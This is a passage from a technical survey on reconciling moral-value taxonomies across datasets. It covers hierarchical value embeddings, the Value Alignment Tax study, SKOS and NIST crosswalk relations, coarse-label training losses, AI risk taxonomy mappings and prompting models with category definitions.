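where s is the similarity of two texts, scaled by a constant, and the sum runs over all the other texts in the batch. Reducing this loss pulls i and j together relative to everything else. The researchers calculate it at each level of the tree and average the results. Two texts in favour of equality attract each other at every level, while one about equality and one about reciprocity attract each other only at the level of fairness. Texts must also point the same way, so support for equality and opposition to it do not count as a match.

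A second stage of training links the theories. The researchers grouped similar texts from all the sources and had GPT-4.1 summarise each group in a sentence, such as "Take money from the rich and give it to the poor." These 274 sentences serve as common reference points, and training moves each text, whichever theory it comes from, towards the sentence that fits it.

To test the embedding, Kim and colleagues checked whether texts with closer labels were also closer in the embedding. On this measure, the embedding beat two existing models by over 20%. The correlation between the similarity of texts and the number of levels they share improved by over 50%. These gains are partly expected, because the same trees guided the training and defined the right answers. They show that a model can learn several levels together, but not that the trees are correct. The baselines also had no training on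 these labels, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of value data in general.

The fairness branch has five members: fairness, justice, reciprocity, trustworthiness and equality. It has no label for desert, the idea that people should get what they deserve, although the paper cites the work by Atari and colleagues that split fairness into equality and proportionality. The hierarchy keeps a good deal of detail but loses this distinction. A Reddit comment that human annotators labelled proportionality must go under justice, reciprocity or general fairness, or be labelled only at a higher level.

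VALUEFLOW also measures how strongly a text expresses a value. Language models compare texts in pairs, and a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores from −10 to 10. Models disagreed about whether a score was positive or negative 48% of the time when they rated texts directly, and 29% of the time when they compared them. The comparison-based scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, against 2.1 to 4.2 for direct ratings by single models.

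Kim and colleagues used these scores to measure how a model responds when prompted to express two values at once. Similar values combined roughly additively, so asking for more of one and less of the other shifted the response in about the expected proportion. Opposed values interfered with each other. When the researchers asked a model to reject two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other barely moved or even rose. This fits Schwartz's circle, and it means a single control for two opposed values would have unpredictable effects.

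### What a broad score can conceal about training

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) examines how pushing a model toward one value changes the others. It uses an older list of 56 Schwartz values, grouped into the original ten broad values. A language model wrote 264 everyday scenes covering 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of the 56 values, it then wrote one action expressing the value and one suppressing it, which gave 29,568 actions. The model under test rates each action from 1 to 5 before and after an intervention, and Chen and Shen average the ratings within each of the ten broad values.

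They report two main numbers, the gain and the tax. The gain measures how far the target value moved in the intended direction. The tax measures how strongly changes in the ten values correlate across scenes. It is 0 if every value changes independently, and it counts all joint movement, desirable or not.

Interventions with similar gains could have different taxes. Putting two examples in the prompt raised security by 0.08 in DeepSeek-V3.2, with a tax of 0.11, and by 0.07 in GPT-4o-mini, with a tax of 0.15. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The figures below are averages over several stages of training, except for fine-tuning on hedonism, which has only one.

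| Target | Gain, DPO | Gain, fine-tuning | Tax, DPO | Tax, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | −0.148 | −0.118 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Suppress power | 0.093 | −0.011 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.091 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.081 | 0.253 | 0.111 | 0.110 |

Both methods moved security the wrong way. The tax is small and hardly varies with success. Under the published formula, a tax of 0.12 implies a typical correlation of about 0.04 between changes in two values, leaving out each value's correlation with itself. One of the paper's charts implies a correlation closer to 0.13, which is still weak. Chen and Shen's claim that the joint movement is uneven is better supported. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, were often among the values most strongly tied to the rest.

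These results are for the ten broad values, and averaging can hide changes in the narrower values within them. Universalism contains nine narrow values, including equality, social justice, inner harmony and a world of beauty. If training raised the score for equality by 0.9 and left the other eight alone, universalism would rise by only 0.1. If it also lowered social justice by 0.9, universalism would not change, and the tax would not reflect either change. Hedonism contains only two narrow values, so a change of 0.9 in one moves the average by 0.45.

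Two of the paper's case studies suggest that such cancellation could happen. In one, a model had helped at a health fair when asked, but after the intervention it took charge, reorganising the crowd and assigning roles, which illustrates a stronger expression of being capable. In the other, a model had asked for clearer guidance when staff dismissed its family's concerns, but after the intervention it accepted the treatment without objection, which illustrates weaker self-respect. Both values are grouped under achievement, so if one intervention had both effects, the achievement score could stay the same.

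Chen and Shen checked whether the 56 narrow values and the ten broad ones rank the values similarly by tax, but even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out narrow values moving in opposite directions within a broad one. Since the 56 narrow ratings exist, the simplest remedy is to report the change in each alongside the averages. This would still leave out desert, which is also missing from this list, so a developer who trained a model toward equality couldn't learn from these scores whether it had become less willing to reward the worker who did 80% of the project.

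### Values with more than one parent

Some narrow values belong under two broader ones, though a strict tree gives each value only one parent. In the Schwartz tree that VALUEFLOW uses, hedonism appears under both openness to change and self-enhancement, humility under self-transcendence and conservation, and face under self-enhancement and conservation. Yeste and Rosso also place these three values in two groups each, so their group sizes for openness, conservation, self-transcendence and self-enhancement add up to 22, although there are only 19 values.

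Placing hedonism under two parent categories is more accurate than assigning it to one, but it complicates the totals. A sentence about enjoying good food counts toward both openness and self-enhancement, so an analyst who adds up the groups counts it twice. The shared label would also make the two groups look more closely related than if hedonism had a single parent.

Researchers who start from the same theory also build different trees.

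| Narrow value | Parent in the Touché data | Parent in Value Alignment Tax |
|---|---|---|
| A secure family | Benevolence: caring | Security |
| Being humble | Humility | Tradition |
| Social recognition | Face | Power |
| Accepting one's lot in life | Humility | Tradition |

Some of these differences arise because the older list has no separate categories for humility or face. But the placement of family security reflects a real disagreement about whether it mainly concerns love or safety. In the largest source of Touché arguments, 7.4% of the 7,368 arguments appeal to a secure family. Under the other tree, these roughly 545 arguments would gain a security label if they didn't already have one. Scores for "security" from two datasets can therefore measure different things.

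Equality has no settled parent category either. Schwartz's theory puts it under universalism, along with peace and the protection of nature, while moral foundations theory originally put it under fairness. In the American data from Atari and colleagues, equality grouped with care. Putting equality and desert under fairness is therefore one choice among several. As long as the builder stores the narrow labels, another researcher can put them under different parents and recompute every total.

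## Crosswalks: mapping tables that keep the original labels

A hierarchy works best when everyone accepts the same tree, but even researchers who start from the same list of values disagree about where equality or family security belongs. A crosswalk is a table in which each row lists a category from one taxonomy, a category from another and the relation between them. It doesn't require a shared tree. Each dataset keeps its own labels, and someone who disagrees with a row can edit it without changing the data.

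### Types of relation

The simplest crosswalk shows only which categories are related. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, reserves the term "concept crosswalk" for such tables. They are useful pointers to further reading, but a dataset builder can't tell from them whether it is safe to merge two categories. Deleting the relation types from a more detailed mapping reduces it to this form. This loses information, as merging labels does, and recovering it means rereading both taxonomies.

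The best-known set of relation types comes from SKOS, a vocabulary for thesauri and classification schemes. The *SKOS Reference*, published by the web standards consortium W3C, defines five such types.

| SKOS relation | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | The two are interchangeable for a wide range of uses | Purity in the Reddit corpus and purity in the MFQ-2, which share a definition |
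| closeMatch | The two are interchangeable for some uses | Care in the Twitter corpus and care in the Reddit corpus |
| broadMatch | The second category is broader | Equality on Reddit, fairness on Twitter |
| narrowMatch | The second category is narrower | Fairness on Twitter, equality on Reddit |
| relatedMatch | The two are associated, but not as broader and narrower | A model's false statements, users' excessive trust in the model |

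The choice of relation affects what software does with the data. As Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* explains, a program may be allowed to merge two categories linked by exactMatch but not two linked by closeMatch. exactMatch is also the only one of the five relations that carries over from one mapping to the next. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software can conclude that A exactly matches C. W3C deliberately left this property out of closeMatch because small differences could add up over several steps.

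The same thing can happen when people use exactMatch too freely. Suppose one builder declares fairness on Twitter an exact match for fairness in Social Chemistry, and another declares fairness in Social Chemistry an exact match for fairness in morality-as-cooperation, a theory with seven moral domains. Software would then treat the Twitter and morality-as-cooperation labels as the same, although nobody had compared them. Morality-as-cooperation has separate domains for reciprocity and property, while the original moral foundations theory counted reciprocity as part of fairness.

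SKOS has no relation for categories that partly overlap, which is a serious gap for moral values. NIST offers a better set of relations: equal, subset, superset, "intersects with" and no relationship. NIST also asks mappers to state whether they compared the categories' wording, meaning or practical results. Two rules that are identical except that one says "users" and the other says "individuals" overlap in wording but may be equal in meaning.

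### A crosswalk for three datasets

The table below is one possible crosswalk between the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and the justice task of ETHICS, based on their guides and examples. The Twitter label "Fairness" includes its vice, cheating.

| First category | Relation | Second category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit equality | Narrower than | Twitter fairness | The older theory treated equality as a kind of fairness. |
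| Reddit proportionality | Overlaps with | Twitter fairness | Both cover fraud, but Twitter's annotators marked "No justice, no peace" as non-moral. |
| Reddit equality | Overlaps with | ETHICS impartiality | Both cover equal treatment. Only equality covers equal outcomes, and only impartiality covers a parent who skips a daughter's usual snack. |
| Reddit proportionality | Overlaps with | ETHICS desert | Both cover pay for work. Only proportionality covers general calls for justice, and only desert covers entitlements that nobody earned. |
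| Twitter fairness | Overlaps with | ETHICS justice | Both cover discrimination. Only Twitter has general praise of fairness, and only ETHICS has the skipped snack. |

No row is marked "same". The relation in the second row is based on a single tweet, which the Twitter annotators may have mislabelled. If they did, "narrower than" would be the better relation there too. A builder could settle this by relabelling a few hundred tweets under the Reddit guide.

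Matching categories by name would have produced a different table. "Cheating" is the vice opposed to fairness in the Twitter corpus, but in the Reddit guide Trager and colleagues list it among the vices opposed to loyalty, presumably because people cheat on their partners. Elsewhere in the guide, they treat punishing cheaters as a matter of proportionality. Someone who matched the word alone could map tweets about fraud to loyalty. They also list "fairly" as a typical word for equality, but use a sentence about treating every person fairly as an example of care. Proportionality and desert, whose names have no word in common, are among the closest categories in the table.

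The crosswalk matches items by topic, whereas an ETHICS label of 1 or 0 records whether a justification is reasonable. An unreasonable claim of desert is still about desert, so a builder training a classifier to detect desert should ignore these labels and use both reasonable and unreasonable claims as positive examples.

### Splitting categories instead of merging them

Researchers who work on image segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a picture to a category such as "road" or "building", have faced the same problem. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022) combined six datasets of streets, rooms and everyday scenes using three rules from earlier work:

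- If two categories have the same definition, merge them.
- If one category lies inside another, keep the narrow one and create a second category for the rest of the broad one.
- If two categories overlap, create three: the shared part and what remains of each.

The Cityscapes dataset, for example, has one category for riders, while Mapillary Vistas separates cyclists, motorcyclists and other riders. The combined taxonomy keeps the three narrower categories. The rules reduced about 340 categories across the six datasets to 194. Most mergers therefore presumably joined categories that were the same, such as roads in several sets of driving pictures, without losing distinctions.

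Applying the third rule to equality on Reddit and impartiality in ETHICS would create three categories: treating people equally, equal outcomes, and sticking to one's usual treatment of someone. These categories are sensible, and philosophers already distinguish the first two. But somebody would have to read the 1,325 equality comments to sort them into the new categories.

That reading would be harder than looking at pictures, because a pixel normally belongs to one object and an annotator can often see whether a rider is on a bicycle or a motorcycle. A comment can express equality and proportionality at once, as a demand for equal pay for equal work does, and "The bonus wasn't fair" contains too little information to choose between them. The remainders are also less clear. Other riders are still recognisable as riders, but fairness without equality and proportionality would be a mixture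 of need, rights and general talk of justice, with no agreed definition.

Even the image datasets had conflicting labels. Cityscapes labels a banner hanging on a building as "building", but Mapillary Vistas labels it as "banner". Liu and colleagues report that such conflicts substantially reduce the accuracy of models trained across the datasets, and that relabelling the images would be expensive.

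### Training on coarse labels without relabelling

A crosswalk lets a builder train one model on both coarse and fine labels. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes a method for images in which the model predicts only the finest categories. The probability of a coarser category is the sum of the probabilities of the fine categories inside it. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that sum, a loss that *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) calls log-sum-prob.

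Suppose a model assigns a text a probability p(E) of 0.5 for equality and p(P) of 0.2 for proportionality. The loss depends on the text's label.

| Label on the text | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Proportionality | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Fairness, if the two exclude each other | p(E) + p(P) = 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Fairness, if the two are independent | 1 − (1 − p(E))(1 − p(P)) = 0.6 | 0.51 |

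The independent version suits the Reddit corpus better because a comment can have both labels. It multiplies the chance that equality is absent (0.5) by the chance that proportionality is absent (0.8), which gives a 0.4 chance that neither is present and a 0.6 chance that at least one is. A more flexible option follows the rule for overlapping image categories and uses three separate classes: equality alone, proportionality alone, and both. Under independence, their probabilities would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which also add up to 0.6. A model with three classes can instead learn from the data how often the two concerns appear together.

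A model trained only on the coarse label "fairness" can't learn to distinguish equality from proportionality. If the model had given equality 0.2 and proportionality 0.5, every loss for "fairness" in the table would be the same. It could swap the two categories throughout the dataset without increasing its loss.

Training on coarse labels can also strengthen a guess that has no evidence for it. Most models that choose one category turn a raw score for each category into probabilities that add up to 1. In the example where the two concerns exclude each other, the probabilities are 0.5 for equality, 0.2 for proportionality and 0.3 for neither. One training step of size 1 on the raw scores, using the fairness label, raises the probability of fairness from 0.70 to 0.79. Nearly all of the gain goes to equality, which rises to 0.585, while proportionality rises only to 0.206. The model therefore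 favours equality more strongly than before, although the label doesn't distinguish it from proportionality.

Finely labelled items correct this, because a text marked "proportionality" has a high loss whenever the model favours equality. The Reddit comments could supply these labels while the tweets supply more examples of fairness in general. This should work well if the model is usually right about which concern a tweet expresses, but if it is usually wrong, training would entrench its mistakes. BERT's poor results for proportionality, even on Reddit, are a reason for caution. A builder should also have people relabel some of the tweets to test whether the distinction carries over.

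The formulas also depend on the crosswalk being accurate. They treat every fairness tweet as an example of equality, proportionality or both. If an annotator gave the fairness label to a tweet demanding free medicine for people who can't afford it, training would push the model to classify this appeal to need as equality or proportionality. An "other fairness" class would avoid this, but it would need its own labelled examples.

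The method has failed at least once. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* reports trying the loss for object detection, where an unlabelled part of an image could be background or any object the dataset's annotators hadn't been asked to mark. That left so many possibilities that the model had little to learn from. A fairness label leaves far fewer possibilities, so the method may work better with it, but the evidence for the method comes from images, not moral texts.

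### Crosswalks between AI risk taxonomies

Working crosswalks exist for AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's taxonomy of risks and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that link it to other organisations' taxonomies. A company that has sorted its systems under one taxonomy can look up the corresponding risks in another while keeping its own categories.

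The tools store each mapping as a row in a text file, using SSSOM, a format designed for sharing mappings. The sample rows in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* record the two risks, the relation, the method used to find it, the author and the date, with space for a comment. One sample links "violent crimes", a hazard in the MLCommons benchmark, to IBM's "harmful output" as a relatedMatch. Another links "nonviolent crimes" to the same IBM risk with an even looser "see also". Neither link would justify merging data, since "harmful output" covers much more than crime.

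The atlas's page on hallucination, meaning false or unfounded output, shows why the relation type should stay visible. It lists "confabulation" from NIST and "overreliance" from OWASP, a software security organisation, as related risks. Confabulation is another name for roughly the same problem. Overreliance means that people trust the output too much, which can happen even when a model rarely hallucinates. Merging all three would mix examples of model behaviour with examples of user behaviour.

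People can write the mappings by hand or let software propose them. IBM's software can find risks whose descriptions have similar embeddings, or use a language model to judge whether two risks are related (an "LLM query"). IBM lists "essential human verification" as the next step after either method. IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* also instructs contributors to verify the mappings, but doesn't specify how many people should check them or what to do if they disagree.

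Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Atlas Nexus* that the system now includes nine taxonomies. They also report that their online demonstration had received over 5,700 visits and that early feedback was informal and positive. They give no figures for the accuracy of the mappings, so the system is better evidence that people can build and use such crosswalks than that the mappings are correct.

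Taxonomies that divide risks by different principles are especially hard to connect. IBM groups risks by where they arise, such as in training data or in a model's output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that this complicates mappings to regulation because regulators group risks by the kind of harm. A legal rule against discrimination could correspond to several IBM risks, some about data and some about output, and each of those could also cover harms that the rule doesn't.

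Many taxonomies are not in a format these tools can use directly. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the MIT risk taxonomy, which organises 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, comes as spreadsheets, while IBM and Eticas use standard machine-readable formats. Other taxonomies appear only as text in research papers. Someone has to convert these before mapping them, and may have to guess what a category includes if the paper gives only its name.

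### Giving a model the categories when it reads the text

A language model can apply a taxonomy given in a prompt, which may remove the need to combine training labels. Chen and colleagues take this approach in *MoVa*. They assembled 16 datasets, including three questionnaires, but left them in four separate frameworks: moral foundations theory, Schwartz's values, morality-as-cooperation, and common morality (a list of ten rules such as "do not deceive"). For each text, they gave the model the categories of a single framework and asked which applied.

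*MoVa* found that asking about all the categories in one prompt works much better than using a separate prompt for each. On the Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, the framework's other name for purity. To find out why, the researchers used separate prompts again but told the model which other foundations it had already found in the text. That alone improved F1 by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as the combined prompt. The model evidently does better when it can consider a category alongside related ones. If so, a prompt that lists equality and proportionality together might separate them better than two separate prompts, although *MoVa* doesn't test this.

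Chen and colleagues also compared prompting with Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on pooled tweets, Reddit comments and news. Mformer did better on new texts from those three sources. On texts from elsewhere, the prompted model usually did better, including on all five foundations in three of the four datasets compared. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's pooled examples, but the version without this training still did best in 12 of 20 comparisons on the outside datasets. Training on pooled labels therefore helped with texts from the same sources, but was less useful and sometimes harmful for texts from other sources.

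A prompt can also add a category that the training data never had. When the researchers included liberty, one of the proposed new foundations, GPT-4o-mini made only one mistake identifying it in a set of 132 short vignettes (F1 of 0.97). Psychologists wrote the vignettes to illustrate particular foundations, which probably made them easy to classify. On a larger set of everyday moral rules, the prompted model did about as well as a BERT model trained on liberty labels.

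It is less clear that definitions help. Adding them to the prompt made no significant difference for moral foundations. For morality-as-cooperation, the prompt with definitions scored best in four of the seven domains, the plain prompt in two, and an older word-frequency model in one. Chen and colleagues suggest that these domains are more complex or less covered in training data. Definitions should matter most when a dataset uses a word unusually, as in the Reddit guide, where "No justice, no peace" counts as proportionality.

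Trager and colleagues tested this with the Reddit guide. They measured how far a model's labels for each comment overlapped with the human ones, from 0 (no overlap) to 1. GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.63 with the guide's definitions and 0.58 with 20 labelled examples. Qwen3-30B, which doesn't reason first, scored 0.46 with definitions but 0.72 with 30 examples. The researchers warn that this measure may overstate the models' performance because most comments have few labels. Still, the results suggest that definitions can replace labelled examples for some models and not for others. The models in these two papers are all small or fairly old by current standards, so today's best models would probably make better use of a written definition.

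A distinction that the prompt leaves out is lost, even with separate frameworks and definitions. *MoVa* uses the five original moral foundations, so its prompt has a single category for fairness.

Prompting a model with definitions reduces the need to pool labels for training, but labels are still necessary for testing. If the only human label on a tweet is "fairness", a model that answers "equality" and one that answers "proportionality" both look correct. To find out whether a model can separate two values, a researcher needs some texts that people have labelled with both values in mind.

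### Expert time, disputes and upkeep

Large crosswalks take a lot of work. Denmark's older list of occupation codes has 570 entries and its newer one has 559, which makes 318,630 possible pairs. The national statistics office has published a table that matches only 332 pairs, and researchers have had to work out the remaining matches themselves. Ma, Huang and Haensch (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Advance Crosswalks?*, tested whether four small language models could help. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of codes, then chose the best match from those it had rated highly.

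The best model reached an F1 of 70% against the official table, compared with 57% for a method that chose the code with the most similar embedding. Agreement between the models was modest, with a highest kappa of 0.56. Newer models would likely do better, but these results support IBM's advice to have people check the proposals. The procedure also allowed at most one match for each older code, so it couldn't record that an old occupation had been split into two. It couldn't have recorded that fairness corresponds to both equality and proportionality, either.

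Moral taxonomies are much smaller. The Twitter corpus has ten moral labels and the Reddit corpus has seven, counting thin morality, so a complete crosswalk has 70 pairs, most of them obviously unrelated. Two people who know the annotation guides could probably draft it in a day or two, whereas relabelling 35,108 tweets with three annotators each would take over 100,000 judgements. The time needed to write a crosswalk is therefore a weak reason to merge categories in datasets like these.

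Disagreement between experts is harder to deal with. NIST advises mappers to write down the intended use before they start, have other experts review a sample, and give a reason for each relation. Later users can then see whether a mapper counted need as a form of fairness and why, though these steps won't make experts agree. Two mappers who can't agree can also publish separate tables for the same data. A builder who merges the labels has to make the same decision, and everyone who uses the merged dataset has to accept it.

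Mapping at the finest level of detail isn't always worthwhile. Ma and colleagues note that mappers usually do this, for the same reason that builders should store fine labels. But NIST points out that a document may have 1,000 low-level concepts, and that mapping them all could take too long and give users detail they don't want. A developer who needs only a filter for unsafe prompts has little need for a crosswalk between fifteen kinds of harm.

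Crosswalks also go out of date. *AI Risk Atlas* described four groups of risks in March 2025, and IBM has since added a fifth for AI agents, so mappings of the earlier version are now missing rows. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings between its AI risk framework and other standards, including one to an international risk standard that the provider revised in August 2025. NIST staff check that each submission represents NIST's own framework accurately. The listing rules don't require a similar check for the other document, so errors in how a mapping represents it could go unnoticed.

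Moral corpora change less often than risk taxonomies, but the theories behind them do too. If psychologists split loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to group, someone will have to revise the loyalty rows of every crosswalk, but the labels on the tweets and comments can stay the same.
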